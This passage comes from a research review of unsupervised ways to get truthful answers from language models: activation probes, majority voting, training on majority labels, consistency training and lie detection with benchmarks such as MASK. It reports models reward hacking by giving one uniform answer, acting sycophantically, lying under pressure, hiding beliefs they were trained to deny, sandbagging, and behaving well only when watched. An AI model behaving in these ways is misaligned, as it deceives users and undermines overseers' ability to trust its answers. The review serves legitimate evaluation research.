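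The study tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods. One prompting method uses a model's labels as examples for its next round of labelling. The study used this method in place of ICM because it is similar, takes less compute and has similar accuracy. The study also tested probes trained on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that they would work on harder questions.

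For each maths problem, the methods had to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The researchers gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature:

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a character agrees with the solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| The solution has extra punctuation marks | Changed by less than 5 points |
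| The solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features to the model. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so it would be hard to use this explanation to predict which feature will cause trouble next.

Another test used short political statements, each labelled for factual accuracy and for political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Every method followed political leaning when the prompt asked for it, and nearly every method still followed leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt asked whether the statement was accurate. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods followed the comments' toxicity at least as closely as their explicitness.

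Unbalanced training data had less predictable effects. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the maths solutions in the training data were correct. This was expected, because every "Yes" text was then true and every "No" text was false, so normalisation should have removed the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. For the same reason, the two methods should also have done worse when every solution was incorrect, but they did as well as with balanced data, or better.

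The last kind of test mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and the political claims scores in between. The researchers measured this by calculating the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths solutions. A share near 50% means a method was about as confident about politics as about maths. No unsupervised method and no method trained on easy questions reached 60%, although some ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic, because the two kinds of text are so different that some methods just distinguished maths from politics.

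They tried two remedies. The first combined CCS with training on easy labelled questions, in the hope that the labels would exclude irrelevant features. The second, ensembling, combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some of them tracked the truth. In one version of ensembling, each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. Another version gave more weight to probes that did better on the easy questions.

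The remedies helped in some tests but not reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that matched factual accuracy more closely than political leaning when the model was prompted for accuracy. If most of the probes in an ensemble match political leaning, they will outvote the rest.

### When truth is the most salient feature

These methods work when truth is the most salient difference between the texts they compare, as it often is. The texts in a contrast pair differ only in their answer, and once normalisation has removed the effect of the answer word itself, truth may be the main difference left. Burns and colleagues found this on many ordinary datasets. On three tasks, ICM nearly matched training on correct labels.

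The model must also be able to judge the claims. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. The model's knowledge has to be salient enough for unsupervised methods to find as well. When Farquhar and colleagues used an older model, T5-11B, to classify the topics of texts, all the unsupervised methods were close to chance. A probe trained on labels succeeded, which showed that the information was in the activations.

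The wording of the prompt can change which features are salient in a model's activations. Chinchilla's activations gave poor results on TruthfulQA with a standard prompt and better ones when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers. An evaluator needs labels to choose between such prompts in a principled way, because the loss can be equally low whether the method has found truth, a character's opinion or a random word.

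Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind can go undetected. Suppose a company uses an unsupervised method to look for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The method may have done well on school maths, where the answers are known, but follow some other feature in use. With no labels to reveal the error, the company might discover it only after serious harm. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on data that contains the expected difficulties and has known answers, though they note that a real task may still involve a difficulty nobody thought to include.

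## Repeating a question and trusting the majority answer

Contrast-consistent search uses a model's activations, and internal coherence maximization uses the probabilities a model gives to labels. An evaluator without access to either can still ask a model the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. The agreement rate among these samples is now a common measure of a model's confidence. Researchers have also trained models by rewarding them for giving the answer that most of their samples give.

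### Voting among a model's own answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency decoding in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). A model works through a question step by step, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and does this N times. The method ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer:

y* = arg maxₐ Σ 1[yᵢ = a]

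Here yᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and 1[yᵢ = a] is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. Voting suits mathematics because many lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies majority voting with Condorcet's argument. Samples from one model meet his independence condition on any single question, since each is a separate random draw. But a model that is right on most questions can still favour a wrong answer on some, and taking more samples on those questions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Extra samples only give a better estimate of which answer the model favours.

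Counting votes requires short answers that a program can compare. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extends the idea to longer texts such as biographies. It generates several more texts from the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with them. If the other texts do not support a sentence, the method treats it as a likely hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. The reasoning is that facts the model has learned about a person will recur across samples, while invented details will vary.

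### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges, and then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form, the measure is

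H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

| The ten answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, in ten different wordings | 2.30 | 0 |
| Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, in ten different wordings | 2.30 | 0.80 |
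| "Sydney", ten times | 0 | 0 |

The 0.80 is the sum of 0.25 for the group of seven answers, 0.32 for the group of two and 0.23 for the single answer. The first two rows have the same entropy when answers are grouped by wording, but different entropy when they are grouped by meaning. But the last row, where every answer is wrong, has the same semantic entropy as the first, where every answer is right.

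Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly excluded errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data. The method's usefulness as a measure of confidence therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are arbitrary.

### An audit of 265,000 answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared agreement among repeated answers with ground truth. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each compared two models or two kinds of prompt. They drew 50 samples for every question, 265,000 in total, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Half of the results were for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rest were for the AIME, an American mathematics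 competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Ding measured the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right. All twelve correlations, one for each combination of model, prompt and test, were positive but modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. They were higher on the AIME than on GPQA in every case, as one would expect if agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when there are more wrong answers to choose from.

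The table gives the GPQA results. The first three rows come from direct questions, and the last two from a separate group of participants who tested the effect of a chain of thought.

| Model | Majority answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong among those entries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
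| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 52% | 59% | 39% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller models did, but it was no more accurate than mini. Its majority answers were right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. The 80% threshold helped little because about 71% of wrong majority answers passed it, compared with about 83% of right ones.

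The threshold was more informative when mini used a chain of thought. About 73% of right majority answers passed, compared with 39% of wrong ones. A majority answer had a 58% chance of being right overall and a 72% chance if it passed. The improvement came mostly from better answers rather than a better signal. Using a chain of thought clearly raised accuracy, by about seven percentage points on each test, but its effect on the correlation was too small to be certain of.

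Agreement was more useful for deciding how many samples to draw. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears, and it needed 60% fewer samples for the same error rate. Agreement worked badly for choosing between models. A system that started with a cheap model and passed low-agreement questions to a more expensive one reached at most 36% accuracy across the two tests, while mini alone reached 40%. The system sent the hard questions to GPT-4.1, which was more confident on them but not more accurate.

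### Errors that come back

Many of the confident errors recurred across participants, whereas sampling noise would have given them different wrong answers. On 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a confidently wrong result, even though they had written their own prompts. Some of these may be faults in the answer key, since Ding found a few GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

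Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than the science. Ding asked the models 48 questions again with the options reordered. Mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models also avoided option D, whatever it contained, choosing it about 15% of the time instead of the expected 25%. Fifty samples with the options in one fixed order cannot reveal this bias, because it affects all fifty in the same way.

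Ding found a similar pattern in another provider's models after asking three Claude models 48 of the GPQA questions ten times each. The largest, Opus 4.7, gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten runs on 88% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher. When Sonnet and GPT-4.1 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected from their general preferences for certain letters. Opus and GPT-4.1 did so in 6 of 12 cases, which could be chance.

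These samples are small, and the models in the main audit are old. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length before it answers, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of late-2026 models. The participants also did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison in May 2026 with a recorded version, and GPT-4.1 again showed more agreement than mini at the same accuracy. The Claude models are more recent and reason internally, so the problem is less likely to be confined to one old model family. But the audit gives no reason to expect that the most capable model will always be the worst case.

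A model can make confident errors even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al., 2025) found that trivial changes to a prompt sometimes led a model to give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it could consistently answer correctly. Repeating the changed prompt would not expose the error, but comparing the answers to the original and changed prompts would.

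### Training on the majority answer

If the majority answer is usually better than a single answer, a developer can train a model to give the majority answer every time. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, did this with test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without using the answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
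2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each of 32 of the samples receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded samples more likely, and the next round starts with the updated model.

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On MATH-500 the method did almost as well as training on the test's real answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters also improved, from an average of 26.8% to 35.0% over four tests. On GPQA the gains were small, and the Qwen model's accuracy fell slightly.

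The trained models became more accurate than the original model's majority vote, even though that vote supplied their first labels. Single answers from the trained Qwen model were more accurate than a vote among 64 answers from the original. Zuo and colleagues point out that the labels improve as the model does, because every round uses a new vote.

### How wrong labels can still help

On the AIME, only 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten samples give 5 three times, 12 once and six other numbers once each. The label is the most common answer, 5, which is wrong. The six samples with other wrong numbers still correctly receive a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are right.

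A high share of correct rewards doesn't show that training favours right answers, because it mostly reflects how many wrong answers didn't match the label. In the example, only the three samples that give the wrong answer 5 earn a reward, and the one right sample earns nothing. Training on this question alone would make 5 more common.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation by considering many questions together. Each training step adds up the changes from a batch of questions and applies the total to the weights, which all questions share. In the paper's measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong labels can do more harm if their errors push the weights in the same direction.

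The length of the total shows how much this matters. If B changes have a typical length s, and ρ is their average alignment (0 for unrelated directions, 1 for identical ones), then

‖total‖² = Bs²(1 + (B − 1)ρ)

If each question in the study's batch of 256 produces a change of length 1, unrelated changes mostly cancel out and give a total of length 16. With correct labels, the researchers measured a small alignment of 0.022 on questions that the model's majority got right, which is enough to give a total of about 41. The errors due to wrong majority labels had an alignment of 0.0002 to 0.0004, no more than random rewards would produce, and a total of about 16. The useful part grows in proportion to the batch size, while the errors grow only in proportion to its square root.

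Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by corrupting correct labels in two ways, and found that errors with a common cause did far more damage than random errors at the same rate. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the expected direction of the update stayed the same as with correct labels. When they instead reversed the same share by picking the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the cosine similarity to the correct direction fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, the similarity was negative, so training would have made the model worse.

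Information can also pass from one question to another. Of 66 hard test problems where the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps of training on other problems, about three times as many as resampling alone would have changed.

After those 20 steps, though, the accuracy of the majority vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct answers raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues could not explain this gap by the direction of individual steps. Errors from successive steps had begun to add up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The researchers expect majority labels to fail where the same misconception affects many questions, or where training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate.

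### From agreement to uniform wrong answers

Longer training reveals a failure that does not appear within 20 steps. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same Qwen model with the majority reward on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, and tested it on other problems. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward jumped. Training with correct answers kept improving the model.

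The model now wrote a string of essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the highest possible reward because all the samples for a problem agree, and the reward, as Shafayat and colleagues observe, encourages consistency "independently of correctness". It is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend.

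A gentler version of the process happens within each question. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how a full round of training would change p, the probability of the majority answer:

new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose this factor is 2, and a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, the wrong answer has a probability of about 96% and the right one about 2%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues prove that it reaches the same result if the majority answer never changes and its probability keeps rising. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that the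 probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not the answer is right.

The proof covers a single question and assumes that its majority answer stays the same, so it does not contradict the finding that training on other questions can correct a wrong majority. He and colleagues saw both effects. They trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. When they trained it on problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right.

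Tuning did not prevent the collapse. He et al. compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence and varied the main training settings, and almost every run improved and then declined. With the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways. A reward based on the probability of the whole response produced very short ones, since every added word lowers the probability. Rewards for low entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

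How long a model keeps learning from such rewards depends on what it knew beforehand. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models, which had been trained on a lot of mathematical and scientific text, learned useful skills from these rewards in those fields, while Llama models did not. The Llama models reached high training rewards sooner, but often through reasoning that did not support their answers. A Llama model did learn from weak rewards after further training on mathematical text and examples of explicit reasoning.

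He et al. propose using the time until collapse as a quick test of which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from that training. They describe the test as free of ground truth, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match the correct ones, and finding that point seems to require the correct answers.

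### Remedies and what they depend on

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons a majority vote can give a wrong label. There may be too few samples, so that chance decides the winner, or the model may favour a wrong answer however many times it is sampled. They show that the second kind of error generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Their method addresses the first kind by making training more cautious on questions where the vote is unreliable. It equalled or beat the best comparable method in 24 of 30 tests.

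Several other remedies also use only the model's own answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when the consensus is strong, and otherwise rules out answers that are probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards all the information in the minority answers, one of which may be right. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the one-third of DAPO problems on which the original model's answers agreed most, and the model then improved through three passes over the data without collapsing.

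Filtering for strong consensus works well only if the model is rarely confidently wrong. It would have worked poorly for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where nearly half of the majority answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong.

Fixed labels prevent the collapse to a single answer more directly. Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from the original model before training began. A model that answers every problem with the same number then gets almost no reward, because the labels differ from problem to problem. Training became much more stable, with similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model contributed far less to the correct update than fresh ones, despite being nearly as accurate. Fixed labels also keep any errors the original model made.

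Small training sets avoid collapse too. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. With so few problems, the model can settle on an answer to each one without changing its general behaviour much. This helps explain why test-time training, which often uses a few dozen questions, looked so successful. In one run, accuracy on other tests rose even though almost all of the 32 majority labels were wrong. The model still learned the wrong answers to the training problems, which would have misled an evaluator who wanted answers to those problems.

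The remaining remedies use information from outside the vote. Shafayat et al. could stop training near peak accuracy by checking the model on a labelled 1% of the DAPO problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks candidate answers with external tools, so a popular wrong answer can lose its lead. He et al. recommend tasks where a solution is hard to find but easy to check, such as writing programs that must pass tests.

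In one of their experiments, a model combined given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, then judged its own solutions. Its judgments became less accurate around step 200, as it began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model's real success rate kept rising. This is encouraging for arithmetic, where checking a solution takes one calculation, but many questions in alignment evaluation have no such easy check.

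### Consistency across related questions

A broader proposal is to train models to be consistent across different questions, instead of across repetitions of one. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers miss many faults because they judge each response separately. Its main example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model may agree with two users who hold opposite views, and each answer may sound equally reasonable on its own. Developers can see that the model is following the user only by comparing the two answers.

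They suggest adding a consistency term to the usual training objective:

maximise L(θ) + λE[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

L(θ) is the ordinary objective for a model with weights θ, such as matching good example responses, and λ sets how much the new term counts. The function φ is 0 if the responses y₁ and y₂ to the related prompts x₁ and x₂ are consistent, and −1 if they are not. Consistency can require the same answer, as for a question and its paraphrase, or different answers. For instance, a model that learns that a statement is true should call a contradictory statement false.

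The same formula can compare a model's behaviour with its description of that behaviour. For example, a model could predict which requests it will refuse, and φ would check the prediction against the model's actual refusals. Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two responses fit together is often easier than specifying the right response to each, so this kind of training could use far more data than people can label. They accept that some versions still need ground truth. For example, training a model to state its chance of being right requires knowing how often it is right.

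Asking GPT-4.1 mini a question 50 times in the same form did not reveal that its answer depended on the order of the options, but asking it with the options in three different orders did. Related questions are a harder test because an error passes only if it persists when the question changes.

As a training target, though, consistency between paraphrases has the same flaw as the majority reward, since a model that always gives the same answer is fully consistent. Rules that require different answers to different questions would exclude that solution, but they would still allow a coherent set of false beliefs. Pres and colleagues expect degenerate solutions of this kind, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore advise developers never to train on consistency alone, and to combine it with ordinary training or limit how far the model can drift.

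A large experiment shows that this danger occurs in practice. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave each of 108 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, one of four known faults. To produce sycophancy, for example, they trained models on conversations in which a user always proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. The resulting models also confirmed wrong proposals. Africa and Mani then trained the models with seven consistency methods and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

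The most successful methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment (a broad tendency toward harmful behaviour after training on a narrow harmful task) in about 75%. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12–42% of runs. Two of the methods train a model to respond to a prompt containing a user's opinion as it would to the same prompt without one, which is very close to what Pres and colleagues propose for sycophancy.

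Africa and Mani explain part of this with a result about selection. Suppose a method samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, such as the one the model is most confident in. Selection then makes sycophancy more common if higher-scoring responses are more often sycophantic, and less common if they are less often sycophantic. The effect grows with the number of samples. But training a model on its own unselected responses accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults. In general, faults that came and went between samples tended to fade, while stable ones tended to grow.

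The experiment only partly tests the proposal. Africa and Mani gave their models the faults on purpose, and their methods did not include the ordinary training that Pres and colleagues want alongside consistency. Pres and colleagues cite the result, which still undermines the hope that consistency training is harmless when it fails to help. A developer would need to know which faults a model has, and how stable they are, before applying it.

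Pres and colleagues also discuss a model that behaves consistently well only because it expects to be watched. Strong pressure to be consistent might help such a model by encouraging it to form a stable picture of itself and its situation. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately might report that it intends to deceive. This training would work only if the examples used to check the model's descriptions included the behaviour it was hiding.

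## Detecting lies by comparing a model's statements

Consistency checks find errors only indirectly, because a wrong answer can be consistent with a model's other answers. They are better suited to detecting lies, because a lie involves a mismatch between what the model says and what it believes. An evaluator who knew both the statement and the belief could identify the lie without knowing which was true. But evaluators usually have to infer the belief from the model's other statements.

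### Honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests had conflated. A model is honest if its statement matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the truth. It lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends someone to accept the statement as true.

Tests such as TruthfulQA mostly measure accuracy, though developers have often reported their results as evidence of honesty. A model can raise its score by learning more facts, even if it remains just as likely to deny those facts when given a reason to.

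Honesty is harder to define when the model is unsure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that such a model can interpret a question in several ways. Suppose the model thinks a town has either 10,000 or 20,000 inhabitants, with equal probability. Asked for the population, it could honestly say that it has no settled belief, state the two probabilities, or give the average of 15,000, which it is sure is wrong.

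### How MASK identifies a lie

The MASK benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each one contains a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, along with its true value. It also has a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives the model a reason to state the proposition falsely. The test has four steps, which Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, sets out in detail:

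1. The evaluator asks a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the answers differ, the model has no stable belief.
2. If the proposition is a yes/no matter, the evaluator also asks two related questions. Answers that don't fit the earlier ones again mean that the model has no stable belief.
3. The evaluator gives the model the pressure prompt and records its response.
4. A judge model converts each response into a value of the proposition, or marks it as evasive. A program then compares the value given under pressure with the value given in the neutral answers.

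In about a quarter of the private examples, the prompt itself tells the model the relevant fact, so the evaluator skips the neutral questions.

Suppose the proposition is that tomatoes originated in the Americas, which is true. In the pressure prompt, the model answers customers' questions for a food company that advertises tomatoes as native to Italy.

| Neutral answers | Answer to the customer | Result |
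|---|---|---|
| Americas, Americas, Americas | Americas | Honest and right |
| Italy, Italy, Italy | Italy | Honest and wrong |
| Americas, Americas, Americas | Italy | Lie |
| Americas, Italy, Americas | Italy | No stable belief |

Three of these models tell the customer the same falsehood, but only one counts as lying. A model that believed the origin was Italian but told the customer "the Americas" would also count as lying, even though its statement is true.

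### Results and later scores

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

MASK's scoring method explains part of the second correlation. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lies, so evasive answers and unstable beliefs raise the score. The highest score in the paper, 86.9%, went to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that gave explicitly honest answers on only 13.9% of examples. On another 73%, it evaded the question or had no stable belief. When Ren and colleagues left out examples without a belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also gave each model ten attempts and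 counted a lie if any attempt contained one. The evidence that larger models are less honest is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are no more honest.

The labels also contain errors. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automated procedure gave the same label 86.4% of the time. When they asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier responses had been true, its answers matched the automated labels in 83.6% of cases.

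Scores have since risen a great deal. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning at 95.3% on the private examples. However, evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25–35% of responses across models, so a model that scores 95% may have given an explicitly honest answer only 60–70% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's reports, gives Claude Mythos Preview a score of 95.4%, up from 90.3% for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

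xAI has used MASK to help decide whether a model is safe to release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, reports that the company set a limit of 50% dishonesty, then a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. More recently, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives rates of 1.9% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for its predecessor, but these are not comparable with the earlier figures because they come from a modified test that does not count obvious role-play as lying.

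### Whether the neutral answer is the belief

A good reason to treat role-play separately is that a model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in that role, as *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out. If so, the neutral question reveals a belief that the model does not hold when it speaks to the customer, and the comparison detects a change of context instead of a lie. A real customer would be misled either way, though, so a low score on xAI's modified test doesn't show that a model's statements are safe to rely on.

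Random variation can also look like lying. When a user mentions an opinion, a model may by chance change its answer toward or away from that opinion, and a simple comparison counts every change toward it as a lie. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples across 12 kinds of situation, some from MASK, and had GPT-5 review the labels with access to the correct answers, which changed about 25% of the labels.

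*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests an elicited belief against the model's choices. The researchers ask a model for the probability of some fact θ, then ask it in a separate conversation to choose an action a. If the stated probability P is the belief behind the choice, then

a ⊥ θ | P

Once the stated probability is known, the action should give no further information about the fact. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 50% chance of being ill, and 50 of them are. If it recommends treatment for 45 of the ill patients and 5 of the healthy ones, its choices contain information that its stated probabilities leave out, so those probabilities can't be the beliefs that drive its choices.

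Passing this test is weaker evidence, because a model could act in line with its false statements. The test also requires ground truth for θ, which researchers have for past medical cases but not for a model's hidden goals.

### Cross-examination and unrelated questions

Two methods from 2023 detect falsehoods by asking the model more questions. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model cross-examines another, asking a series of questions about a claim and checking for answers that contradict it. This goes further than semantic entropy, which compares answers to a single question, and it substantially improved the detection of factual errors. But the method tests accuracy more than honesty, because an honest model that is confused about the facts is likely to contradict itself, and a lying model with a well-prepared story may avoid contradictions.

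In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed a model's statement with 50 fixed yes/no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. They recorded how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" on each question. A simple classifier, trained on known lies and known honest answers, then used these replies to detect the pattern that tends to follow a lie. The method requires no knowledge of the lie's subject, but it does require labelled examples for training.

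The detector reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Testing lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues tested detectors on a wider range of lies, including lies that models had been trained to tell. In many settings, both the unrelated questions and probes trained on activations detected lies at close to chance. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* (2026) that such results are hard to interpret, because a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it or may repeat it as a reflex. In either case, the model would not be lying, and a detector that found no lie would be right.

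They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed a belief that their answers denied. One group "knew" the user's gender but, when asked, said they had no information about it. To check that these models had not just memorised a statement of the belief, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form shows whether the speaker is male or female. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the expected gender in 78% of such cases.

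The table compares three detectors on these trained lies and on lies that a model was prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations during its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
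| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on its activations when it answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Part of the fall comes from the threshold used to separate lies from honest answers. Cooney and colleagues set it so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses. The AUROC of the probe on answers, which does not depend on the threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers, but the threshold was wrong for the trained models, and an evaluator without labelled lies from those models could not have known how to correct it.

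A judge model that read the transcripts, including the written reasoning, did much better on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours the judge because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the lying model's belief. Lies would be harder for the judge to detect if the reasoning did not reveal that belief.

Hopkins and colleagues trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to detect their own lies. The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by performing badly on purpose. However, a detector trained on models denying that they could draw pictures with text characters did catch models deliberately playing chess badly, probably because both involve a claimed inability. The detectors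 seem to have learned the surface features of each kind of lie.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 without such training when asked whether a transcript contained a lie. This result is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the score partly measures how well two language models agree, and because some of the transcripts included an explicit instruction to lie.

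### How human liars stay consistent

Police officers and courts have long treated a changing story as a sign of lying. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants to test this belief. It reports the gap between the averages for liars and truth-tellers in standard deviations, a measure called g. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, g can be converted into the chance that a random truth-teller is more consistent than a random liar. This chance equals the AUROC, so the results can be compared with those for AI lie detectors.

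| What the studies compared | g | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Statements by one person at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| A statement and independent evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

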